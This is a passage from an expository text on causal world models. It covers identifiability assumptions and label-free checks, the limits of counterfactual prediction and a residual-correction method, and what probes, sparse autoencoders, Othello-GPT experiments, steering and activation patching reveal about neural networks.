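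Those scores may be too high. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) that MCC can reach 0.97 for codes that mix the true variables if those variables are correlated, and that having more codes than variables also inflates it. A-JEPA had six codes for Reacher's two joint angles and 14 for the cube task's seven variables. The other models had the same number of codes, so the extra codes alone don't explain A-JEPA's lead. But the lead can't be attributed specifically to action variation, because the visual experiments did not vary the range of actions and A-JEPA also differs from the other models in its loss and predictor.

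On Reacher, A-JEPA also learned a link from the code for the inner joint to the code for the outer one. When Liu and colleagues changed the inner joint's code, both parts of the arm moved in the decoded prediction. When they changed the outer joint's code, the inner part stayed largely unchanged. This is weak evidence that the model discovered the link's direction, because its codes have a fixed order and the predictor allows links only from earlier codes to later ones. It could not have learned a link from the outer joint's code to the inner joint's.

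In a further test, the models were trained on three kinds of robot and evaluated on two others. After 20 steps, A-JEPA still predicted its own future codes with an R² above 0.90, well ahead of both alternatives. This is evidence of stable prediction, but the true variables were not available for comparison, and a stable code can still mix several of them together.

### What such theorems license

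The A-JEPA theorem applies to a trained network only if its world and its training meet every assumption. The predictor then matches the true transition probabilities between individual variables and, because no effect occurs within a time step, also predicts the result of setting any one of them, within the range of states and actions in the data.

Training data can sometimes show that a condition fails, but they cannot fully establish that it holds. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) makes the general point that a hypothesis may imply something that data can refute, while a rival model in which the hypothesis is false still fits the same data. For example, if Klindt and colleagues' assumptions hold, including the Gaussian one, each code's next value should be r times its current value plus Gaussian noise, and a clear departure from this refutes them. But even if the codes pass this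 test, the true variable could be the exponential of a code. The images would be the same, but the network would have recovered the variable's logarithm, so the promised linear recovery would have failed without any sign in the data.

The table lists checks that need no labels.

| Assumption | Sign of failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One frame determines the state | Earlier frames improve predictions | Hidden causes that leave no trace in earlier frames |
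| Separate noise terms and no effects within a time step | Prediction errors for different codes are correlated | Mixtures whose errors happen to be uncorrelated |
| Actions vary the mechanisms enough | The differences in w, computed from the codes, are close to linearly dependent | Whether the codes are the true variables |
| Training found the best solution | Separate runs disagree after reordering and rescaling | An error that all the runs share |

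Velocity will often cause a failure in the first row because a single frame does not show it. The third check works because stretching each variable separately cannot create or remove linear dependence between the differences. The last check would have caught the light tunnel failure without knowledge of the true settings, because five training runs on the real images produced vastly different graphs.

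The number of variables is partly checkable too. In Klindt and colleagues' simulations, the codes' variance spread evenly over all the available dimensions until there were more codes than variables. Randomising the actions is a better way to establish that the noise is independent of the action than checking afterwards.

Even if a model recovers the causal variables perfectly, someone still has to find out what each code represents and what its values mean, such as which code is the cup's position and which value means ten centimetres to the left. A simple start is to move the cup by hand, leave the knife alone and see which codes change. If the network has learned u and v, both codes will change.

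## Does the model know what would have happened otherwise?

As the first two barometer models illustrated, a model can recover every causal variable and correctly predict the result of every intervention, yet still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise in a single event. For example, if a robot pushes a cup off a table, the camera may have missed something, such as a wet patch, that affects whether a gentler push would have left the cup on the table.

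Let Y(a) be the outcome under action a, and Y(a′) the outcome that action a′ would have produced in the same event. The individual effect of switching actions is Y(a′) − Y(a). The average effect is the mean of this difference over all events that look alike to the model beforehand. It equals the mean of Y(a′) minus the mean of Y(a), so we can estimate it by trying each action on different occasions. To find the individual effect, we also need to know which outcome under a′ goes with which outcome under a. Statisticians call this pairing the coupling, but we observe only one outcome from each pair.

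### Two worlds that no experiment can separate

Nayebi's two coin-toss worlds differed only in their coupling. *Counterfactual World Models* gives a version of the two worlds with a continuous outcome. A hidden disturbance U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The outcome under a is U in both worlds. Under a′, the outcome is U in the first world and 1 − U in the second.

Since 1 − U is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds. A model of either world therefore passes every factual and interventional test in the other. But if someone takes action a and observes 0.9, action a′ would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. Switching to a′ never changes the outcome in the first world, while in the second it lowers the outcome half the time and raises it the other half, with an average effect of zero.

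We already know both distributions exactly, so more data can't help, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies. The answer that minimizes the worst possible error is 0.5, which is also the best answer without having seen the outcome.

A better generative model doesn't help either. Such a model turns random noise into outcomes, and some can also run backwards to recover the noise behind an observed outcome. Running the model forwards from that noise with the other action gives a counterfactual, but the data don't determine which one. Suppose the model has learned to output the noise itself under a. Under a′, it could output either the noise or 1 minus the noise, and both versions would fit the data equally well. If the observed outcome under a is 0.9, one version predicts 0.9 under a′ and the other predicts 0.1. *Counterfactual World Models* proves this in general: relabelling the noise separately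 for each action, in any way that preserves its distribution, changes no factual prediction but can change the counterfactuals. With Gaussian noise, for example, flipping the sign for one action has this effect.

Some counterfactual questions about groups can be answered. In the driving example, never braking would cause 1,680 collisions in 10,000 moments, and 232 collisions occurred at the logged moments when drivers did not brake. The other 1,448 must therefore belong to the 2,600 moments when drivers did brake, so about 56% of those moments would have ended in a collision without braking, compared with the actual 14%. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) shows which counterfactual probabilities experiments can determine when the causal graph is known. None of this shows whether braking prevented a collision at one particular moment.

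### Correcting a prediction with the observed outcome

An extra assumption can supply the missing coupling. The method in *Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the disturbance has nearly the same effect whichever action the agent takes. With μ(a) for the model's average prediction under a, the estimate is

Y(a′) ≈ observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a)

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the disturbance, so the model only has to predict the effect of changing the action. The method needs no retraining, but the predicted difference must be causal, so the log must cover both actions and have no hidden confounder.

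A boat runs its motor for one second in an unknown current. The model's predictions, averaged over currents, are 2.0 metres of travel at low power and 3.0 metres at high power. The boat runs at low power and travels 1.4 metres. Had it run at high power, it would have travelled an estimated 1.4 + 3.0 − 2.0 = 2.4 metres, whereas the uncorrected model would predict 3.0. The 2.4-metre estimate is exact if the current is the same everywhere.

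Suppose instead that the opposing current is 0.6 metres per second at the start and grows by 0.06 with each metre travelled. The boat covers 1.36 metres at low power, so the estimate for high power is 2.36 metres. The true answer is 2.33, because at high power the boat would have reached the stronger current sooner. Halving the travel time to half a second cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.03 metres to 0.0075.

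The error is second-order in the time step because the motor and the current act as separate forces. Over a short time h, each moves the boat by an amount proportional to h, and the two movements add. The motor changes the current's effect only by carrying the boat to a place where the current differs. That distance is proportional to h, and the changed current acts for at most time h, so the interaction is proportional to h². The current's own effect shrinks only in proportion to h, so the correction removes a growing share of the uncertainty as steps get shorter.

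If the two effects add exactly, only this rule is always exact. *Counterfactual World Models* also proves that, under its short-step assumptions, no other method using the same information can guarantee that the error falls faster.

### When the correction fails

The method relies on the physical assumption that the forces are separate, and a worn motor violates it. Suppose motors of this type deliver 70% of the commanded power on average, so a forward command of 2 moves the boat an average of 1.4 metres and full reverse moves it −1.4. This boat moves only 1.0 metre forward because its motor delivers half the power. For full reverse, the method predicts 1.0 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 metres, but the true answer is −1.0. The uncorrected prediction of −1.4 is closer. Shorter steps don't help, because the error shrinks no faster than the movement.

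Contact between objects causes a different problem. If a gust pushes a robot's gripper just far enough to miss a block, the block stays still, but it might have shot forwards under a different action. In a block-pushing simulator, the correction explained at most 6% of the variance in the block's velocities, even when the average predictions were exact. Predictions that ignored the observed outcome explained 20–39%.

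Whether the correction works also depends on the choice of coordinates. For an underwater vehicle, it works on the sine of the pitch angle but not on the cosine, because tilting the nose up or down by the same amount gives the same cosine, so the observed value doesn't show which way the disturbance pushed. The correction doesn't work on raw pixels either. Adding the difference between two average images to a picture of a boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat.

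Factual data can reveal some of these failures. For instance, if outcomes vary more under strong commands than under weak ones, the disturbance probably scales the command. But factual data can't show that the interaction is small. In the example with U and 1 − U, outcomes have the same spread under both actions, yet the correction fails completely in the second world.

### Results in simulation

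The main experiments used rendered simulators of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm, liquid transport and an underwater vehicle. Each step included a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target. Frozen encoders (pretrained image networks with fixed weights) turned each picture into features, and a predictor learned from ordinary transitions. A separate readout, trained on labelled frames, converted the features into joint angles and positions, which the correction used. The simulator then replayed each event with the same disturbance but a different action, to give the true outcome for that action.

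The table shows how much of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes each method explained on the first four simulators, with two families of encoder.

| Prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Copy the observed outcome | 7–44% |
| Trained model, no correction | 38–46% |
| True simulator, disturbance unknown | 49–51% |
| Trained model with correction | 86–96% |

When the correction used an outcome from a different disturbance, at most 6% of the gain remained, so the gain comes from information about the particular event. Without the labelled readout, the correction still reached 73–94%. The underwater vehicle needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

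A hindsight-planning test then measured how often a planner could find a command that would have reached a goal in an event that had just happened. With the corrected model, which used the observed outcome, it succeeded in 35–69% of events. With the true simulator but not the outcome, it succeeded in 14–23%. When it was also given the true disturbance, the simulator's planner succeeded every time, so the learned model's advantage came from the information in the outcome, not from being more accurate than the simulator.

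The benefit is specific to the disturbance that occurred. Reusing the correction over three successive steps helped when the same fault persisted, but made little difference when each step had a new disturbance. When there was no disturbance, it reduced the success rate by 4–15 percentage points, because the residual then contained only the model's own error.

These results are strong for cases where the assumption roughly holds. The main simulators used disturbances that mostly add to the action's effect, and the experimenters chose actions at random, which ruled out confounding. When they replaced the robot hand's motor offset with a fault that scaled the command, the corrected model did worse than predicting the overall average, while the uncorrected one still explained 41–42% of the variance. Someone applying the method to a real robot therefore needs to know how its disturbances combine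 with its actions.

### Building the coupling into a causal graph

*WhatIf* proposes a model that could in principle handle contacts. The model infers the hidden physical situation, including masses, friction and random noise, from an observed transition. It then builds a graph of which objects affect which, and how strongly, under the action taken. To answer a counterfactual question, it keeps the inferred situation, builds a new graph for the alternative action and predicts the outcome.

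For example, a gripper pushes a red block into a blue one. The first graph has a link from the gripper to the red block and another from the red block to the blue one. If the robot had grasped the red block instead, the second link might disappear, leaving the blue block where it was. The average correction can't distinguish these cases, because whether a push would have moved the blue block depends on the masses and friction in that event.

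The graph and the shared hidden situation supply the coupling, so the answers depend on whether they are right. One training term is meant to keep the inferred situation independent of the action. The model also predicts a counterfactual outcome, infers the situation back from it, and checks that the original action reproduces the original outcome. This check catches inconsistent models, but both worlds in the example with U pass it. In the second world, an outcome of 0.9 under a becomes 0.1 under a′, and switching back to a gives 0.9 again.

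This matters for the proposed planner, which rejects a change of plan if it would too often turn out worse in the same situation. The probability that switching makes things worse is 0 in one world and 0.5 in the other, and no amount of factual data can distinguish the two. The reliability of the safety check therefore depends on the assumed structure.

*WhatIf* proposes using a simulator to run alternative actions from the same state with the same random seed. It also proposes comparing its inferred effects with the average correction and testing versions without the regenerated graph. It reports no results, so we don't yet know whether the graph improves predictions when objects collide.

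### Replaying the same world

Paired simulation is the most direct check on a counterfactual prediction. The simulator runs an event once, then returns to the same starting state and runs it again with the same disturbances but a different action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator, for *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* In a typical case, another vehicle emerges from a side street ahead of a car carrying a camera, and the model must predict what the camera would have recorded if its car had accelerated.

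Each of 186 cases was run three times, once as it happened, once with alternative driving, and once with the alternative driving but without the key event, such as a car emerging. The second run is the true counterfactual. A prediction scored 1 if it resembled that run as closely as possible and 0 if it matched the run without the event. Two existing models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.24–0.38 when given only the earlier frames and the new path.

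The low scores are unsurprising because nothing in the earlier frames shows that a car will emerge. The models were answering an interventional question, although Vista's developers had described such predictions as counterfactual. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same models the later frames. The researchers estimated the distance to each visible point, redrew the scene from the new camera position and let the models fill the gaps. Scores rose to 0.64–0.70.

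Most of the gain came from redrawing the scene. Pasting the redrawn pixels over the original predictions already scored 0.65–0.68, so the improvement is weak evidence about the models' own causal knowledge. The other vehicles also followed fixed scripts, so they could not react to the camera car, which is reasonable for about a second of driving but not much longer.

In *Twin Rollouts*, Ma, Shi and Xu (2026) propose a related method for a model's own generated videos. The noise used to generate each video is known exactly, so the model can reuse it with different actions. Their note describes the framework but includes no experiments. Knowing the noise determines what would have happened in the model's generated world, but the relabelling problem remains for the real world. Paired simulation has a similar limit, since it tests whether a model matches the coupling that the simulator's programmers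 chose.

### Should counterfactual ability be a requirement?

People often ask causal questions about events that have already happened. After a crash, an investigator wants to know whether braking earlier would have prevented it. An engineer debugging a robot wants to know whether a failure came from a bad decision or bad luck. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adds credit assignment, which means working out how much each decision contributed to a result. It stresses that a valid comparison must change only the decision. If a robot tries a different grasp in the alternative scenario but the object is also lighter, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the grasp. A model that predicts only the effects of interventions can't determine what would have happened in any of these individual cases.

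Credit assignment needs less than this suggests. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents by comparing what happened with what other actions would have produced under the same randomness. In a game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, for example, the comparison keeps the obstacles the same. They prove that any structural causal model with the correct transition probabilities gives the right learning signal on average, provided its counterfactuals are computed exactly. A wrong coupling can therefore make learning noisier without biasing it. In the example with U, the effect is 0 every time in the first world, while in the second it varies widely but also averages 0.

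In the dinosaur game, Kim and colleagues recovered the noise from an ordinary generative model and reused it under other actions. This procedure can't identify individual counterfactuals. Agents trained this way hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained on independent simulations. Results for the second group varied enormously across the 15 training runs, so a few failed runs may account for much of the gap. Better learning is not evidence that the model's individual counterfactuals are true.

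The main argument against the requirement is that, outside a simulator, no experiment on a single event can check the answer. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that data can refute claims about the outcomes of each action separately, but can refute claims about how those outcomes are paired only if they violate some general bounds. Repeated trials help only if the disturbance persists. For example, if a motor has a constant fault, an engineer can return the robot to its starting position and try the other action, but must still assume that nothing else relevant has changed.

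Statisticians have had the same dispute over medical treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to choose treatments partly by what would have happened under the treatment not given. Mueller and Pearl had given an example in which only counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that Mueller and Pearl used some of the available data only in the counterfactual analysis. It proves that, under their minimal assumptions, an analysis based on interventions always reaches the same conclusion about harm when it uses the same information.

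According to *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), part of the disagreement centres on whether adding unobserved variables can make every probabilistic causal model deterministic. Pearl holds that it can, and Dawid denies it. If some events are irreducibly random, there may be no hidden variable U to hold fixed, and so no single fact about what the other action would have produced.

The ability to answer counterfactual questions is better treated as a separate claim than as a condition for calling a world model causal. A planner that maximises the average result doesn't need this ability, and requiring it would make the causal label impossible to verify for almost any real robot. When a model is used to assign blame or explain a particular failure, anyone claiming it has this ability must state the assumption that links what happened to what would have happened otherwise, such as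 separate forces or a known mechanism. If nobody can defend such an assumption, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends reporting uncertainty or bounds instead of one confident answer.

Such bounds can be wide or narrow. Suppose one grip succeeds in 60% of randomised trials and another in 70%. If the first grip fails in a trial, the probability that the second would have succeeded in that trial could, without further assumptions, be anywhere from 25% to 100%. If the second grip succeeds in 98% of trials, the probability is at least 95%, and the engineer can reasonably blame the choice of grip.

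## What readable features show

Experiments on the world are slow and sometimes impossible, so researchers often look for evidence inside the network instead. If a model has learned how storms and barometers are related, part of its internal activity should track the storm and another part the barometer. Researchers can look for these parts with a probe, which is trained to detect a quantity they name in advance, or with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into features without labels.

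### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the trained network on many inputs with known answers, such as weather records that note whether a storm followed. The researcher records the network's activity at one layer, often several hundred numbers per input, and the probe learns to predict the answer from these numbers. Most probes are linear, so they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network unchanged. The probe's score is its accuracy on new inputs.

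A high score means that the network's activity contains information about the quantity in a form that the probe can extract. That information was already in the input, so the network may not have done anything to produce it. For example, *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes were right 94% of the time on a trained language model and 84% of the time on the same kind of model with random weights.

The probe may also do the work itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Its remedy is a control task, in which the same kind of probe has to learn random labels, such as an arbitrary category for each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

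selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on random ones, it can fit almost any labels, so its 97% is weak evidence about the network.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses three other controls: the network before training, the words of the prompt alone, and random numbers in place of the activity. The words alone can be very informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activity with 94–98% accuracy. A simple classifier given only the conversation text reached 92–98%.

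### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activity, x. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list, z, often 16 to 64 times as long. Its decoder multiplies each entry of z by a learned direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

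The entries can't be negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each entry then stands for one concept.

To find out which concept a feature represents, a language model reads passages on which the feature is active, writes a description of it, and uses the description to predict where else it will be active. The interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such descriptions depend only on when a feature is active, not on how it affects the behaviour of the model that contains it.

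High scores are weak evidence that the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On a real language model, autoencoders with key parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders often score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

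### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of a readable world model is from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

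They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might have computed the board itself. This is unlikely, because nonlinear probes on the random network were still wrong on at least 25% of squares.

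To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited it. In each of 1,000 test cases, they chose one square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe read that square differently, for example as black instead of white. They repeated the adjustment at later layers because those layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

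The edit is informative because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so the network's predictions can be checked. The result is good evidence that the network has learned how legal moves depend on the board, even for positions unlike any in its training data. It does not test whether the network has learned how each move changes the board. Edits to action-conditioned models are harder to interpret because there are usually no known rules to check the results against.

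*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Those roles swap colours every turn, so a probe must combine a disc's owner with whose turn it is to work out its colour, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with the colour labels. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's representation of a square by adding a single direction to the activity at each layer, with about as few errors as the earlier method.

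Garg later measured how much of the board a predictor could get right from who placed each disc and when, without working out any flips. The answer, about 80% of squares, is the floor in this formula:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74%, below the floor, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine-and-yours probe scored 99% and recovered 92% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

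Other results show that the board explains only part of the network's behavior. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network also uses shortcuts. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games. That network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board.

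### A definition with guards against trivial cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned this style of evidence into a definition. Let M be a simplified description of the world, such as the Othello board or a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan. A network contains the world model M if

g(internal activity) = φ(world)

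where φ gives the correct description of the world and g reads the same description from the network. Both functions must be simple. For example, g might have to be linear. Without this restriction almost any network would qualify, because a complicated enough g could do all the work.

Even with simple functions, the definition admits some uninteresting cases, so they add three further labels:

| Label | Requirement | Example of what it excludes |
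|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function of the input gives M | A barometer reading already listed in the input |
| Emergent | No equally simple function of the output gives M | A storm feature in a network trained to issue storm warnings |
| Causal | M determines the output or some aspect of it | A feature that later layers ignore |

In a network that learned to predict the next character in product reviews, a single neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when researchers held this neuron at 0 and positive text when they held it at 1. The neuron meets the causal requirement for the sentiment of the output, although it doesn't determine the next character.

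"Causal" here means that the network's output depends on the feature, not that the network represents what causes what in the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to future work. All three labels could therefore apply to a network that fails the own-action standard.

### The same features with different answers

Suppose two networks each have one unit for the storm and one for the needle, and each generates a day's weather using the probabilities from the barometer example. The first generates the storm and then sets the needle from it, while the second does the reverse.

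Each combination of storm and needle occurs as often in one network as in the other. A probe for either variable scores 100% on both networks. A more powerful probe can't distinguish them either, because the recorded activity of the two units has the same statistics in both. But if we hold the needle unit at "low" and let the rest of the network run, the first network generates a storm 30% of the time and the second 79%.

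The causal hierarchy theorem also applies inside a network. Recording activity is passive observation, so being able to read two variables from it shows that information about both is present, but not how the network computes one from the other. Linear probes also can't detect whether a code has been rotated, since they read a cup's position just as well from codes that mix it with a knife's.

Probing several layers can hint at which feature the network computes from the other. If the storm is readable at layer 2 and the needle only from layer 5, the network probably did not compute the storm from the needle. But the needle might already be present at layer 2 in a form that the probe can't read.

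### Reading the dependence itself

To distinguish the two weather networks, we need to know how one feature affects the other. We can change one unit and watch the other, or trace the weights that connect them. Nanda and colleagues traced the weights for empty squares in Othello-GPT. Each word in the input names a square where someone has played, which means that the square is no longer empty. From these weights, they calculated the signal that the first layer sends to later positions when a move appears in the input. They compared this signal with the direction that the probe reads as "empty". The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). The network therefore marks a square as not empty by sending later positions a signal that someone has played there.

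Other researchers have traced parts of the rule for flipping discs. Cao and colleagues describe a circuit in which a neuron activates after a move that traps discs, and its output changes the colour of those discs in the network's representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the whole process as two steps, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

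A circuit shows how one quantity depends on another inside the network, but not whether the world works the same way. For Othello, we can check that against the rulebook. If we traced a connection from barometer needle to storm in a weather network, we would know what the network predicts when someone presses the needle, but we would still need a real barometer to check the prediction. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues add that disabling a circuit shows only what that change does on the prompts tested. It does not rule out that another circuit could produce the same behaviour.

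### Readable features that the network may not use

A network can contain a feature that has no effect on its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a layer in which one part contains the world model but later layers use only the other part. With hundreds of dimensions to choose from, a linear probe can easily find some aspect of the world that the network never uses.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for this gap in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved during training. Xun studied six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model from the first point, step 1,000. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activity at one layer and compared the change in the model's answer with the change caused by random directions of the same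 size.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random ones. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the answer the wrong way. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. Xun describes features that become readable before they become causal, but steering did not work reliably even at the end of training. The results therefore show a gap between reading and steering, but they do not show that the gap eventually closes.

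The results don't prove that the models ignored the variable. The tasks were narrow contrasts between answer formats, so the prompts' wording may have made the variable easy to read. In the two largest models, measurement noise was greater than the largest effect in the study. A replication on OLMo-2, another family of models, found a weaker version of the same pattern.

Editing a single layer may also be too limited. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that the effect of steering one layer disappeared a few layers later, whereas steering a range of layers changed the output. The probe's direction may be a poor choice too. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later activity improved steering by a median of 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe can therefore combine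 directions the network uses with others that merely correlate with the answer.

The gap is not universal either. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found it for two behaviours and the reverse for a third. A claim that a network uses a feature needs its own test, whatever the probe's result.

### What a missing feature shows

Defenders of probing can reply that researchers must find the variables before they can find the mechanisms that connect them. In Othello-GPT, for example, Nanda and colleagues needed the probe's direction for "empty" before they could trace how the network computes it. They argue that linear features are a useful starting point because any linear function of the network's activity can be split into contributions from each of its parts.

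A network can't use a variable that is entirely missing from its activity. If stormy and calm days produce exactly the same activity, everything the network computes from that activity is also the same, so it can't predict any difference between them. But a failed probe shows only that one kind of predictor couldn't find the variable. Someone who had tried only linear black-and-white probes on Othello-GPT could have concluded that it did not track flips, although the information was there under different labels.

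A probe's failure to find a variable is stronger evidence that the variable is absent if the probe finds most variables that are present. Suppose we start by giving the variable a 50% chance of being present, and the probe never reports one that is absent. If the probe finds 90% of the variables that are present, a failure lowers the chance to about 9%. If it finds only 30%, a failure lowers the chance to about 41%. Researchers can estimate this rate by trying the probe on similar networks that they have trained to output the variable.

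A more powerful probe can compute a variable from whatever traces of the input remain, so its success is less informative and its failure is more informative. A researcher should therefore use a simple probe with good controls to argue that a variable is present in a form the network could easily use. To argue that the variable is missing, they should use the most flexible probe they can train and try several ways of labelling the variable.

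## What steering a model's features shows

Probes can find features that a network never uses, so we steer a feature to test whether the network uses it. If we set a forecasting network's barometer feature to "low" and the forecast changes more than it does after random changes of the same size, the feature has a causal effect on the forecast, at least for the inputs tested.

Researchers often call such a feature "causal", meaning only that the network's output depends on it, as in the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. Readers can easily take the word to mean also that the network represents one thing in the world as causing another.

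### What an edit stands for

Suppose a network has learned to forecast storms from the faulty barometer in the first example. With no reading, it gives a storm a probability of 0.3. If we set its needle feature to "low", that probability rises to 0.79. The needle feature therefore has a causal effect on the forecast, although the needle itself has no effect on the weather.

It is tempting to conclude that the network wrongly takes needles to drive storms, since a network that knew better would have stayed at 0.3. But the edit may look to later layers exactly like an ordinary low reading, and 0.79 is the right response to an ordinary low reading. Whether the forecast is correct depends on which event in the world the edit stands for:

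| Event | Correct probability of a storm |
|---|---|
| The needle reads low | 0.79 |
| Someone was already holding the needle down | 0.30 |
| The needle read high, and then someone pushed it down | 0.05 |

In the last case, the earlier high reading is still good evidence of calm weather, and pushing the needle doesn't change that.

The first row gives the correct answer if we treat the edit as evidence, and one of the other two does if we treat it as an intervention. Training only on untouched barometers didn't require the network to distinguish these cases. Its answer of 0.79 shows that it learned the correlation and would mislead anyone who used it to predict the effect of pressing on the needle, but not that its model of the weather is wrong.

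One feature in a model can drive another even when the causation in the world runs the other way. When a doctor infers an infection from a fever, her belief about the fever leads to her belief about the infection, although the infection caused the fever. Similarly, a network that predicts storms from barometer needles computes from effect to cause. If steering its needle feature changes its storm feature, that may reflect sound inference rather than a mistaken representation of needles as causing storms.

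### Edits that separate the two answers

Steering helps show whether a model represents causes when a causal model and a correlational one would respond differently to the same edit, and we know which response is correct. One way to test this is to steer a feature that marks a forced change. If the training data included people pressing the needle, the network may have a feature for "someone is pressing". Switching it on together with the low reading should bring a causal model's forecast back to 0.3, while a correlational model's forecast should stay at 0.79. If the model takes actions as input, we can run the same test without editing any features.

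Another way is to edit a state that the world model has already inferred and then run only the part that predicts the next state. Suppose the state contains the air pressure and the position of a barometer needle, and the pressure determines the probability of a storm tomorrow. Changing the needle's position should not change the forecast, whether we count the edit as evidence or as an intervention, because the needle adds no information about the storm once the model has the pressure. If the forecast changes, the model wrongly makes the storm depend on the needle. Liu and colleagues made this kind of edit to A-JEPA's joint codes, although the fixed order of those codes had already ruled out one direction of influence.

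This test requires a complete state, because if the model has only a rough estimate of the pressure, the needle is still useful evidence and a sound model would change its forecast. The training data also need to include some low needle readings in fine weather, which the faulty barometer provides. If the needle and the pressure had always agreed, a model could fit the data perfectly and still make any forecast from the edited state.

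*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes software for such tests on several types of world model. The software's "intervention replay" reruns a recorded sequence while overwriting chosen activity, and measures how the model's predicted future changes. Users still have to compare that future with the real one. So far, the team has demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions.

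### Matching a network to an algorithm

The basic operation behind many of these experiments is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activity from one run into the other, and lets the second run finish. Challagundla and colleagues score the result by how much of the difference between the runs the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

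For example, the clean run might have a low barometer reading and a forecast of 0.79, while the corrupted run has a high reading and a forecast of 0.05. If copying one unit's activity from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the forecast to 0.60, it recovers 0.55 of the 0.74 gap, or about 74%. This locates activity that affects the forecast but doesn't show what that activity represents.

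An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test a hypothesis about what the activity represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle from animal psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and should output yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, two circles followed by two crosses should get a yes. The hypothesis is that the network implements an algorithm with two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the objects in the first pair are the same, B₂ does this for the second pair, and the output is yes if B₁ equals B₂.

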